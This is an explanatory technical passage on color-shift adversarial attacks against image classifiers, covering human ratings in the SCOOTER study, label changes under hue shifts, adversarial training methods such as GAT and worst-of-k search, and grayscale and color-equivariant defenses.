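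In *SCOOTER*, 346 people rated pictures from six attacks. Three of them change colors: the 2018 color-shift attack, Natural Color Fool, and cAdv, which recolors parts of a picture with a colorization network. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models. The study did not include ColorFool.

Each participant rated pictures from only one attack. Participants first read five color-vision plates, and a single mistake excluded them. Next, they had to pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. In the main part, they rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 altered ones on a five-point scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The program chose the pictures at random, so a participant might never see the original of an altered picture.

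Six more pictures tested attention. Three were so heavily corrupted that anyone should call them modified, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular rating. Participants who failed two or more of these were excluded. For the global color shift, 74 of the 128 people invited remained after all the checks. Seventeen had failed the color-vision test, some probably through carelessness, since many participants never chose the option "I don't see a digit."

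An ordinary significance test can't show that altered pictures look as real as unaltered ones. If it finds no difference, the study may just have been too small. *SCOOTER* therefore uses an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the two average ratings differ by more than a set margin. An attack passes only if the data rule this out in both directions:

$$-0.2 \le \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{altered}} \le 0.2$$

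The margin of 0.2 is based on how much average ratings of unaltered photographs varied between groups of participants. For each color attack, the researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants, and these averages varied by just under 0.2 in either direction.

All six attacks failed the test:

| Attack | Success rate | Altered images | Real images | Gap | Points from automatic metrics (of 40) |
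|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global color shift | 14.2% | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.98 | 21 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.59 | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.72 | 31 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.39 | 21 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.11 | 17 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.87 | 11 |

Even AdvPP, the most convincing attack, had a gap more than five times the margin. Globally shifted pictures averaged close to −1, or "probably modified," which contradicts the claim that they look natural. Nobody had to name the objects, so the ratings don't show whether the pictures keep their labels.

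Participants knew that some pictures were edited and were instructed to count unusual coloring, including grayscale, as a modification. People who see a picture without such a warning would surely be less suspicious. The warning seems to have made participants doubt genuine photographs too, since these averaged below +1 ("probably real") in most of the studies.

### What the 14.2% success rate means

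The attacked network was a ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity noise of up to 4/255. The global attack had up to 1,000 trials per image, as in 2018, yet it fooled the network on only 422 of 2,966 images. Because of how the images were chosen, this result does not show that training against pixel noise protects a network from color shifts.

For each ImageNet class, the researchers started from the five images that the network classified correctly with the highest confidence. They discarded those with watermarks, filters or other visible edits, added replacements where needed, and kept up to three per class. They had already excluded images with more than one ImageNet object, so that a second valid label could not count as an error. This keeps the ratings clean, but it also means the attack was tested on the images where the network was hardest to fool. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, the 2018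 attack reduced an L-infinity-trained network's accuracy to 8.4%.

### Why the simplest attack looked less suspicious

People found images from Natural Color Fool more suspicious than those from a random global shift, even though Natural Color Fool uses the colors of real objects. *SCOOTER* reports that the global attack tended to leave a subtle grayish tint, while Natural Color Fool often colored the whole picture strongly. The gray probably comes from negative saturation shifts, and people can mistake a faded picture for an old photograph.

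The global attack stops at the first shift that fools the network. Natural Color Fool looks for the recoloring that raises the loss most, so it may change the colors much more than necessary. Its single color transformation can also leave individual regions in colors that don't suit them.

The two attacks were also rated on different pictures, because participants rated only images that had fooled the network. The global attack succeeded on 14.2% of pictures, those most easily misclassified after a color shift. Natural Color Fool succeeded on 92.2%, including many that may have needed drastic recoloring. A fairer comparison would use only the pictures on which both attacks succeeded, and the published ratings for each image allow a first attempt at this.

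These results therefore don't show that using knowledge of image regions makes an attack more noticeable. ColorFool might have scored better than Natural Color Fool, since it leaves people unchanged and stops as soon as it fools the classifier, but it also gives many objects unrealistic colors.

### Why automatic metrics disagreed with people

*SCOOTER* also ranked the six attacks on eight automatic metrics, giving five points for first place on each metric and none for last. Natural Color Fool, which had the largest gap in human ratings, came first with 31 points. AdvPP and ACA, which had the smallest gaps, came last.

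Seven of the eight metrics use features computed by another network to compare a set of altered images with a set of real ones. If those features mostly describe the objects in a picture, a dog in garish colors will still count as a typical dog. ACA, by contrast, generates a new picture that only loosely resembles the original, so the picture's features may change more even when people find the result believable.

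The number of images may also matter, because one of the metrics, the Fréchet distance, tends to be larger for small sets. Natural Color Fool had the best distance, 147, with about 2,700 successful images, and AdvPP had the worst, 1,865, with 241. The global shift had the second-worst distance and the second-fewest successful images. Some attacks may therefore have scored better partly because they succeeded more often. Recomputing the distance on sets of equal size would show how much set size affected the scores.

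Metrics that compare each altered picture with its original did little better. *SCOOTER* tested 15 of them against the human ratings. The most consistent, TOPIQ, had a correlation of 0.46 with the ratings of global shifts. Its correlation was below 0.3 for every other attack and about zero for cAdv. The raters usually had not seen the original, and a red car turned blue doesn't look edited even though these metrics measure it as far from the original.

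Distance from the original is more useful for predicting whether people notice a change when they see both pictures. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) showed people two pictures for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether they were the same. The attacks included ReColorAdv, which recolors a picture but limits how far each color may move. The paper that introduced it, *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), had assessed its visibility only with LPIPS, a distance computed from a network's internal activations. People called identical pictures different in only 4.1% of cases.

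LPIPS predicted these judgments well in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, with a correlation of 0.94. That correlation is based on averages for whole attacks at particular limits, which are much easier to predict than ratings of single pictures.

Asking people which of two pictures looks more realistic measures how natural the pictures look, not whether people notice a difference. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) used this question to test an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of recoloring them. People saw the original and altered pictures side by side for two seconds and chose the altered one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if both looked equally real. A red car and its blue copy could also split the votes evenly, although everyone would see that they differ.

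A model that looks at one picture at a time may be a better cheap substitute for human raters. In *SCOOTER*, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave globally shifted images an average rating of −0.91, cAdv's images −1.41 and Natural Color Fool's −1.50, ranking the three attacks in the same order as people did. Unaltered photographs averaged 1.81. Rating all the images with GPT-4o would cost about $5 per attack, compared with about $293 for a study with people. But GPT-4o rated AdvPP's images as more likely real than modified, so it could have passed that attack when people did not.

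### When a hue shift changes the correct label

Whether a recolored picture should keep its label depends on what the labels distinguish. A yellow banana turned green is still a banana, but its label should change if the classifier sorts ripe bananas from unripe ones. A hue shift of about 40 degrees is enough to turn the banana green. If the banana lies on a gray table, nothing in the picture reveals the shift, because changing the hue doesn't affect gray. People would call the banana unripe, and a classifier that did the same would be right about what the picture shows. A hand in the picture would turn greenish and might reveal the shift, but people shouldn't be relied on to work out the original color.

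Traffic signals are harder because color is not always the only clue. Shifting the hue by 120 degrees turns a lit red lamp green. The label "traffic light" is still correct, but "red light" may not be. In a three-lamp signal, the top lamp is still lit, so its position means stop even though its color now means go. People may disagree about how to label such a picture, and if they do, it has no clear correct label.

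In a close-up of a single lamp, color is the only cue to the correct label. Suppose that shifting the hue of a red lamp's picture by 120 degrees makes it identical to a picture of a green lamp in the test set. The classifier must then give both pictures the same label. If that label is "green," the attack on the red lamp succeeds, and if it is "red," the unaltered green lamp is misclassified. Robust accuracy on such a pair can't exceed 50%, however well the network is trained, so the low score would reflect a badly chosen perturbation set.

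A narrower range of hue shifts can solve this. A shift of up to 10 degrees leaves a clearly red lamp red and a clearly green one green. But even a small shift can change the correct label for a half-ripe banana, because its color is already near the boundary between labels. Other objects have a typical color but can be recognized without it. A stop sign turned blue still has eight sides and the word "stop."

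All six attacks succeeded on one of *SCOOTER*'s examples, a photograph from ImageNet's class "green lizard." The name refers to a species, so a biologist might recognize the animal in any color from its build and scales, but most other people would probably rely on its green color. *SCOOTER*'s definition of an adversarial example requires that people still give the altered image its original label. The study didn't test this, so its success rates may include some pictures whose correct label had changed.

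Counting such pictures makes a network look weaker than it is, but training on them can harm the network itself. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found small changes that led people to assign an image to a different class, while models provably robust to those changes kept the original one. Defenses against ordinary adversarial examples made models more prone to this kind of error. A signal classifier trained to ignore hue could likewise keep outputting "red" after the light has turned green.

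### Validating a perturbation set before training

A test for training should ask people to name objects, because ratings of how real a picture looks don't show whether its label is still correct. The following procedure borrows *SCOOTER*'s checks on participants but changes the question:

1. List the classes that color might decide. Color words in their names are one clue, and a large drop in people's accuracy on grayscale copies is another.
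2. Choose pictures at random from every class. Apply random shifts, shifts at the ends of the allowed range, and the worst shifts that an attack finds against a network like the one to be trained. Adversarial training will concentrate on the worst ones, which may also be the most likely to change a label.
3. Screen participants for color vision and attention. Show each person only one version of a picture, mix in unaltered pictures, and ask for a label from the list or "can't tell." Don't mention recoloring, since people might then try to guess the original color.
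4. Decide in advance how large a drop in human accuracy is acceptable, and test whether the data rule out a larger one. If people label 95% of unaltered pictures correctly and the limit is 2 percentage points, about 1,500 judgments of altered pictures and 1,500 of unaltered ones give an 80% chance of confirming that harmless shifts are harmless. The calculation treats the judgments as independent, so a study in which each person judges many pictures needs more.
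5. Check each class separately. With ten equally common classes, an average drop of 1 point could come from a 10-point drop in a single class.
6. If a class fails, narrow its hue range or leave it out of the recoloring. Where the new color clearly determines a new label, change the label too, so that a red lamp turned green enters training as "green."
7. Repeat the test on new pictures after any change to the range. A range adjusted to suit one set of pictures will look safer on that set than it really is.

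## Training on worst-case shifts

After checking that the allowed shifts leave the labels correct, a trainer has to decide how hard to search for damaging shifts at each training step. Recoloring each image at random involves no search and takes the least compute. Trying several random shifts and training on the one with the highest loss takes more. Following gradients, as GAT does, usually takes the most.

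### Random color augmentation

Random color augmentation gives each image a new hue and saturation shift every time it is used in training. This adds little computation, because recoloring an image takes far less than running a network on it.

Hosseini and Poovendran trained a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, using both the original images and color-shifted copies in each epoch (one pass through the training set). The hue shifts came from the whole color wheel and the saturation shifts from the full range of −1 to 1. Accuracy under the color-shift attack rose from 5.7% to 69.1%, while accuracy on the original images fell from 93.6% to 89.9%. The attack fooled the retrained network on about 23% of the images it had classified correctly before the shift, down from about 94%.

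That is a large gain for a method that needs no search and lowers clean accuracy by 3.7 points. But the attack still lowers the retrained network's accuracy by 20.8 points. The attacker may try 1,000 shifts per image, so the network can fail on an image even if fewer than 1% of shifts fool it. Random training rarely includes such shifts. If 1% of shifts fool the network on an image, 150 epochs with one shifted copy each will include only one or two of them on average.

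The wide saturation range probably made the task harder than necessary. Half of the draws change the saturation by more than 0.5, which makes many pictures nearly gray or garish. With GAT's narrower range, the network would not have to learn from such pictures and might lose less clean accuracy.

### The worst of k shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) used a simple search to train networks against rotations and translations. It tries ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. The paper prefers this to gradient steps because the loss rises and falls many times as an image turns or moves, so gradient steps tend to stop short of the worst case. Hue poses the same problem. With GAT's ranges, one training step for hue and saturation looks like this:

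1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. For each image, draw $k$ pairs, each made up of a hue shift between −180 and 180 degrees and a saturation factor between 0.7 and 1.3.
3. Apply each pair to the original image, letting the hue wrap around the circle, and convert the result back to RGB.
4. Run the network on all $k$ versions without computing gradients, and record the loss for the correct label.
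5. For each image, keep the version with the highest loss.
6. Run the network forward and backward on the kept versions, and update its parameters. Adding the loss on the original images helps to protect clean accuracy.

For $k = 10$, the search takes ten forward passes per image and the update takes one forward and one backward pass. These are the totals for each way of training, leaving out the optional loss on the originals:

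| Training method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 |
| One random shift | 1 | 1 |
| Worst of 10 shifts | 11 | 1 |
| Gradient search, 7 steps for hue and 7 for saturation | 15 | 15 |
| GAT, 7 steps for each of six attacks | at least 43 | at least 43 |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. Compared with ordinary training, training on the worst of ten shifts therefore takes a little over four times as long, gradient search over hue and saturation takes about 15 times as long, and GAT takes at least 43 times as long. Including the original images in the update adds one forward and one backward pass to every row except the first.

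Trying ten random shifts and keeping the worst is a weak attack, but training repeats it in every epoch. If 1% of shifts fool the network on an image, random augmentation applies one of them in 1% of that image's training steps, or once or twice in 150 epochs. The worst-of-10 search finds one in 9.6% of the steps, or about 14 times.

Evenly spaced hues improve the search without extra computation, as they do in an attack. The trainer can test ten hues 36 degrees apart, starting from a random angle, so that training still covers every hue over time.

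The program also has to choose the worst shift separately for each image. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), which trains against changes such as snow, haze and brightness, gives every image in a batch its own random change, does this ten times, and keeps the round with the highest total loss. This is a weak search for the worst case, because high and low losses within a batch mostly cancel out. If an image's loss under random changes follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, choosing the worst of ten changes for each image raises the average loss by about $1.5\sigma$, compared with only about $0.2\sigma$ for choosing the worst of ten rounds for a batch of 64.

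The results in the same paper fit this calculation. The worst-of-10 method and random augmentation came within 2.5 percentage points of each other on all seven test sets, which contained street signs and house numbers with changed lighting or weather. Gradient search varied far more, scoring at least 14 points below random augmentation on three of the test sets and 16.5 points above it on one. The tests measured accuracy on ordinary changed images, not under attack, so they provide little evidence about worst-case accuracy.

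Experiments that train on hue alone, or on hue and saturation alone, seem to be rare. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same three methods to hue on SVHN, a house-number dataset, and tests them on images with inverted colors. The worst-of-$k$ method did slightly better than training without recoloring, and the other two did worse. The paper's explanation is that SVHN already contains many hues, so an ordinary network learns to handle them and extra random hues add nothing. SVHN is a poor dataset for comparing the three methods because hue attacks do so little damage on it.

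### How GAT trains

GAT uses gradient search to train a network against six attacks: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and L-infinity noise. Hsiung and colleagues start from a network already trained against L-infinity noise. For every image, the component-wise PGD described earlier takes seven steps on one attack, applies the result, and moves on to the next. It applies all six attacks even if an early one has already fooled the network, so that the network learns from each of them. The parameter update uses only the attacked images.

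All images in a batch share the same order of attacks. The GAT-f version picks this order at random, while GAT-fs searches for the most damaging one. GAT-fs keeps a six-by-six table with a weight for each attack at each position, and at each position it blends the six attacked images using these weights. The gradient of the loss on the final blend shows which weights to raise. A standard matching algorithm then turns the table into a single order.

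Training a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 for 150 epochs took about 16 hours on eight V100 GPUs with random order and 28 hours with scheduled order. The larger WideResNet-34 took 28 hours with random order and 55 with scheduled order. On ImageNet, 100 epochs with random order took about three days on 64 GPUs, or roughly 4,600 GPU-hours. Hsiung and colleagues didn't try scheduled order on ImageNet because of the computation required.

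Training the same ResNet-50 for the same number of epochs on the worst of ten hue and saturation shifts would take roughly 13 GPU-hours, about a tenth of GAT-f's 128, if time grows in proportion to the number of passes through the network.

### A smaller fall from a lower starting point

Hsiung and colleagues attacked each network with one type of change at a time. The accuracies are in percent. For L-infinity training, the ResNet-50s use Mądry and colleagues' method, and the WideResNet-34s use TRADES, a variant that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

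| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | Hue attack | Saturation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Standard | 95.2 | 81.8 | 94.0 |
| | L-infinity | 87.0 | 70.8 | 84.8 |
| | GAT-f | 82.3 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| | GAT-fs | 82.1 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | Standard | 94.0 | 75.8 | 92.3 |
| | L-infinity | 84.9 | 65.7 | 82.7 |
| | GAT-f | 83.4 | 82.3 | 81.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.1 | 50.9 | 72.5 |
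| | L-infinity | 62.4 | 38.1 | 58.4 |
| | GAT-f | 60.0 | 51.0 | 58.1 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34 | Standard | 95.4 | 93.3 | 94.7 |
| | L-infinity | 90.3 | 87.3 | 89.2 |
| | GAT-f | 93.4 | 92.5 | 93.0 |

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a hue attack lowers the standard network's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and GAT-f's by only 1.1. The attack success rate is 14.4% against the standard network and 1.6% against GAT-f. Yet their accuracy under attack is almost the same, at 81.8% for the standard network and 81.2% for GAT-f.

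The drop in accuracy measures how much the network's output depends on hue. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" would have 10% accuracy with or without a hue attack. GAT-f is nearly insensitive to hue, but its accuracy under attack can hardly exceed its clean accuracy, which is 12.9 points below the standard network's. The standard network loses only slightly more than that, 13.4 points, under the hue attack.

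Most of that loss seems to come from defending against pixel noise. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity network's clean accuracy is 8.2 points lower than the standard network's, and GAT-f's is 4.7 points lower still. On ImageNet, the L-infinity network loses 13.7 points and GAT-f another 2.4. If GAT started from these L-infinity networks, its further training raised their accuracy under the hue attack by 10.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on ImageNet.

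L-infinity training may also make a network rely more on color. *The Shape of Events* (2026) rotated the hue of test images in steps of 36 degrees, and the network trained against L-infinity noise lost more accuracy than any of the other eight networks. The suggested reason is that such training discourages the use of fine texture, which leaves color as one of the remaining cues. The L-infinity ResNet-50 in Hsiung and colleagues' tests fits this pattern, since hue attacks fooled it on 19.3% of the images it had classified correctly. GAT starts from an L-infinity-trained network, so part of its training may go toward correcting a weakness to hue shifts that the earlier training made worse.

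GAT's advantage over standard training depends on the network. On the WideResNet-34, GAT raises accuracy under the hue attack by 6.5 points, from 75.8% to 82.3%. On ImageNet the difference is 0.1 points, well within the 2.5-point spread between runs of the attack on the GAT network. When the attacker can change saturation as well as hue, GAT has a small lead on ImageNet, with 48.2% accuracy against 45.8%.

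Under saturation attacks alone, GAT does worse than standard training, by 13.2 points on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and 14.4 on ImageNet. Standard networks already tolerate saturation factors between 0.7 and 1.3, so GAT can add almost no robustness, but it still lowers accuracy on clean images. A standard network is the better choice if it only has to withstand mild saturation changes.

The hue comparison probably understates GAT's benefit, because Hsiung and colleagues' search misses narrow ranges of damaging hues. They plotted the loss across the whole range of each change for selected images, and GAT's curves were flatter and lower than the other networks'. A bumpy curve has more narrow peaks that a grid search could find, so a better search would probably lower the standard network's 81.8% more than GAT's 81.2%.

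### What worst-case search adds

Hsiung and colleagues also trained networks without their search. They altered the CIFAR-10 training images beforehand with random amounts of the five changes other than L-infinity noise, in random order, and then ran ordinary L-infinity adversarial training on the altered images. They did this once from a standard WideResNet-34 and once from one trained with TRADES. These are the accuracies, in percent, with the attacker choosing the most damaging order:

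| Training | Clean | All five changes | Hue, saturation and L-infinity | Brightness, contrast and L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.0 | 29.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 8.1 | 30.0 | 10.1 |
| Random changes, from standard | 88.1 | 28.5 | 18.8 | 8.8 |
| Random changes, from TRADES | 85.4 | 47.5 | 38.3 | 21.2 |
| GAT-f | 83.4 | 67.8 | 40.2 | 30.7 |

Training with random alterations raised the TRADES network's accuracy against all five changes together from 8.1% to 47.5%, and GAT-f reached 67.8%. Random changes without a search account for about two thirds of the total improvement. Hsiung and colleagues conclude from GAT's remaining lead that their search and order scheduling are essential, but scheduling can't explain the lead in this table because GAT-f also trains with random order.

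GAT-f's lead is much smaller, at 1.9 points, in the only combination limited to hue, saturation and pixel noise. The search appears to help mostly against changes in brightness, contrast and rotation. But pixel noise fools these networks so often that it could hide a larger difference in color robustness.

Even the 20-point lead against all five changes may not come from the search. The random changes were fixed before training began, so the network trained on the same altered pictures in every epoch, whereas GAT computes new ones each time. Fresh random changes might have narrowed the gap. The networks without search also seem to have used the TRADES loss, while GAT used the plain min-max loss. And the test used the same kind of search that GAT had trained against, which favors GAT.

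A fair experiment would train several copies of one network on hue and saturation shifts alone, with the same total computing time for each. One copy would train on fresh random shifts, another on the worst of ten random shifts, and another on shifts found by gradient search. The experiment would then measure each copy's robust accuracy on a fine grid of shifts.

Evidence from other kinds of image change suggests that searching for damaging changes helps more when the perturbation set is larger. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) alters images by changing the internal parameters of an image-processing network, and found that random changes were not enough to train the most robust classifiers. Such a network has so many parameters that random draws will rarely find a damaging combination, whereas a global HSV shift has only two, so ten draws already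 cover a good part of the attacker's range.

A cheaper alternative to searching is to tell the network directly that recoloring should not matter. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, add a penalty to the loss on an altered copy $x'$ of each image $x$:

$$L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x'), f(x)\big)$$

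Here $f$ is the network's output, $D$ measures how much the two outputs differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. For rotations and translations, training on randomly altered copies with this penalty matched the robust accuracy of adversarial training without the penalty, with a fraction of the computation. The method should be easy to apply to hue and saturation, since it only requires a program that can recolor a picture.

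### When training becomes unstable

Hsiung and colleagues found that GAT is unstable when it starts from an untrained network, and they attribute this to the number of different attacks. Most of the networks they trained from scratch also had lower clean accuracy than those that began with L-infinity training.

For robustness to hue and saturation alone, an ordinary trained network is a more sensible starting point than an L-infinity network, whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 8 points lower before color training begins. If training is still unstable, it may help to widen the hue range gradually over the first epochs or to keep the original images in every update.

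### When the inner search is too weak

GAT's long hue steps can easily jump over the worst hue. The published algorithm also appears to train on the last shift it reaches instead of the worst one it visited. Keeping the worst shift visited would fix this second problem without extra computation.

One comparison suggests that the extra gradient steps add little to the attack. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation*, attacked standard CIFAR-10 networks with GAT's hue range but only one gradient step. A GoogLeNet kept 81.2% accuracy and a VGG19 kept 75.7%. With ten steps, the ResNet-50 kept 81.8% and the WideResNet-34 kept 75.8%. The networks differ, so this is only weak evidence, but the results would probably be further apart if ten steps were much more effective than one.

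*Functional Adversarial Attacks* cites the difficulty of differentiating the RGB-to-HSV conversion as one reason for using another color space. This difficulty matters less for a global shift, because the gradient with respect to the shift passes only through the conversion back to RGB.

Seven gradient steps take about as much compute as 21 forward passes, which are enough to test hues 17 degrees apart around the whole circle. Sampling is therefore the better default for hue and saturation. Gradient search makes more sense when the attack has many parameters.

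Using the same weak search for training and evaluation can also overstate robust accuracy. During training, the network may become harder to search without becoming more robust, for example if its loss surface leads gradient steps away from the damaging shifts. GAT's flat loss curves are some evidence against this, but only for the images that Hsiung and colleagues plotted. Evaluating with a grid after gradient-based training avoids the problem.

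### Why clean accuracy falls

Insensitivity to hue does not always have to cost accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove that under one main condition, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss. Write $X$ for an image, $Y$ for its label and $G^X$ for the set of all its transformed versions. The condition is

$$Y \perp X \mid G^X,$$

which means that once the set is known, the particular version gives no further information about the label. For hue, a picture's colors must not help to identify the object once everything except the overall rotation of hue is known.

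The proof also assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent any classifier that ignores the transformation, and sets of transformed images that don't partly overlap. Full hue rotation meets the last requirement because every shifted version of an image has the same set of shifted versions. GAT's saturation range doesn't, because an image whose saturation has been raised by 30% can have it raised by another 30%. L-infinity sets also partly overlap, so the theorem doesn't imply that L-infinity training preserves accuracy on unmodified images.

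CIFAR-10 probably violates the condition for hue itself. In a blurry 32-by-32-pixel picture, a blue background makes an airplane or a ship more likely, and a network that ignores hue loses that clue. Even when the shape alone would settle the label, a network with limited training data may learn the color clue more easily. Random augmentation lowered the VGG16's accuracy by 3.7 points, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost by ignoring hue, although part of the drop may come from the extreme saturation shifts.

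House numbers come closer to meeting the condition, since a 7 can be any color. On SVHN, GAT-f's clean accuracy is only 2 points below the standard network's and 3.1 points above the L-infinity network's. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect with rotations and translations on SVHN, where robust training improved accuracy on unaltered images.

### When the budget includes the wrong colors

A hue range that is too wide can teach a model to ignore color that it needs. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* trained robot-control models on pictures with random hue shifts over the full circle, saturation factors from 0 to 4, and wide changes in brightness. On a set of simulated tasks, a model trained this way succeeded 89.8% of the time in color and 90.5% in grayscale. The same model trained on unaltered pictures fell from 89.4% in color to 10.0% in grayscale. The recolored training also made the robot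 resistant to colored spotlights, so the training appeared completely successful on these tasks.

Random recoloring during training hurt performance when a real robot had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. The model trained on unaltered pictures succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials, and the one trained with random recoloring in 48.8%. In 90% of the recoloring-trained model's failures, the robot grasped the wrong ball. When training kept the other changes but left hue fixed, the success rate rose to 95.0%. A second robot model showed much smaller differences, but it often confused the colors even without recoloring in training.

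The paper calls its method adversarial training and states the min-max objective, but it draws the color shifts at random because searching for the worst ones would have taken too much computation. A defense's name and formula may therefore describe a search that its training loop doesn't perform, so anyone comparing defenses should check the loop.

A hue budget wide enough to change the correct label would do more harm with a real search than with random augmentation. Suppose a fifth of the possible hue shifts turn a red traffic lamp green, while the training label remains "red." Random augmentation will show the network a green lamp in 20% of that image's training steps. A worst-of-10 search will find at least one green version in 89% of the steps. As long as the network still classifies green lamps as "green," these versions will tend to have the highest loss, so the search will select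 them.

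## Getting color robustness from architecture or scale instead

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore color shifts by showing it shifts that cause errors. A designer can instead remove the color before the network receives the picture, or build the network so that certain recolorings can't change its output. Large pretrained models may have seen so many colors that they hardly need a defense.

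### Grayscale input

The simplest defense is to convert every image to grayscale, both in training and in use. The formula for gray determines whether this fully stops an HSV attack. Most software uses luma, which changes when the hue shifts, so an attacker can still alter the network's input.

Using the value channel as the grayscale image closes this gap. A global hue and saturation shift leaves every pixel's value unchanged by definition, so a network that receives only value gives the same output for every shift. Its robust accuracy therefore equals its clean accuracy, and no attack search or proof is needed to establish this. The same would hold if an attacker chose a separate hue and saturation for each pixel.

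Value is also a poor grayscale conversion because it makes red letters on a white page invisible. ColorFool keeps Lab lightness fixed instead of value, so luma is the better conversion against that attack.

Classifiers trained on grayscale images lose little accuracy on common datasets. In *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024) trained the same ResNet architectures separately on color and grayscale images. With grayscale, the error rate rose from 7.9% to 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.7% to 33.8% on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. It fell from 25.4% to 24.7% on pictures of car models and from 31.5% to 30.4% on pictures of cat and dog breeds. All four differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

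A network that sees only the HSV value channel would keep roughly 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any global HSV shift if it did about as well as the grayscale networks. That figure is a guess, because those networks probably used luma rather than value. GAT's ResNet-50 kept 81.2% under hue shifts alone, but GAT also defends against noise, rotation and other changes that grayscale doesn't protect against.

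A value-only network would also be a good control for experiments on broader robustness. If a network trained on worst-case HSV shifts resists pixel noise better than a standard network, but a value-only network resists it just as well, then the gain comes from not using color, and the search for worst-case shifts added nothing.

### Equivariance and invariance

Grayscale input fails when color helps to determine the label. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, designed a network that keeps color information but handles an object in the same way whatever its hue. Their design depends on the difference between invariance and equivariance. Write $T_g$ for a recoloring of the image $x$ and $\Phi$ for the features that the network computes from it. The features are invariant if recoloring leaves them unchanged:

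$$\Phi(T_g x) = \Phi(x)$$

They are equivariant if recoloring the image rearranges them in a known way $T'_g$:

$$\Phi(T_g x) = T'_g\,\Phi(x)$$

An ordinary convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture, and each filter responds strongly where the picture matches it. In the first layer, a filter has one weight for each of red, green and blue at every position, so it has colors of its own. Lengyel and colleagues apply each filter in several copies with rotated hues. With $n$ copies, the response of copy $k$ at position $x$ is

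$$[f \star \psi](x,k) = \sum_{y} f(y)\cdot H_n(k)\,\psi(y-x),$$

where $f$ is the image, $\psi$ the filter and $H_n(k)$ the rotation of the filter's colors by $k$ times $360/n$ degrees.

The simplest filter covers one pixel and has the weights (1, 0, 0), so it measures red. Its two copies, rotated by 120 and 240 degrees, measure green and blue. On the orange pixel, the three responses are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. After a 120-degree hue shift they are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, which are the same numbers moved one place along. The responses are therefore equivariant. Their maximum, 0.8, is the same before and after, so it is invariant. (For this filter, the maximum is the pixel's value.)

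Deeper layers preserve the order of the copies by shifting their own weights in the same cycle. Near the output, a pooling step takes the maximum over the copies, which makes the result invariant. Lengyel and colleagues found that without this step, the network was as sensitive to hue shifts as an ordinary one. Equivariance alone does not protect the network, because later layers can still classify the rearranged features as a different object.

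Pooling discards color information, as a toy experiment shows. Lengyel and colleagues colored handwritten digits red, green or blue and trained networks to classify both digit and color, which makes 30 classes, some with very few training examples. The equivariant network reached 91.4% accuracy without pooling and 29.4% with it. An ordinary network reached 71.6% with color input and 24.2% with grayscale input. A network that identified every digit correctly but guessed the color would score about 33%.

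In a second experiment, each of the ten digits had a typical hue, and the network had to name only the digit. Pooling helped when the standard deviation of hue within a class was about 48 degrees or more. Below that, color was informative enough to be worth keeping.

### Why 120 degrees is exact

The filter copies use a rotation about the gray axis, the line from black to white in RGB space. For an angle $\theta$, with $a = (1-\cos\theta)/3$ and $b = \sin\theta/\sqrt{3}$, the rotation matrix is

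$$H = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta + a & a-b & a+b \\ a+b & \cos\theta + a & a-b \\ a-b & a+b & \cos\theta + a \end{bmatrix}.$$

At 120 degrees, $\cos\theta = -\tfrac12$ and $a = b = \tfrac12$, so the matrix becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This only permutes the color channels, as an HSV shift by the same angle does, so every displayable color maps to another displayable color.

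A 60-degree rotation turns pure red, (1, 0, 0), into (2/3, 2/3, −1/3). Screens can't show a negative amount of blue, so a program has to replace this with the nearest color that exists, (2/3, 2/3, 0). The filters don't undergo the same correction, so the rotated pictures and rotated filters then match only approximately. An HSV shift of 60 degrees gives neither of these colors. It keeps the largest component fixed and turns red into pure yellow, (1, 1, 0).

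A network with three copies and pooling is therefore exactly invariant to hue shifts of 120 and 240 degrees, but not necessarily to shifts in between. It loses this invariance if the program normalizes red, green and blue with separate averages, as most image pipelines do. Lengyel and colleagues use one average and one standard deviation for all three channels, and found that this didn't reduce accuracy.

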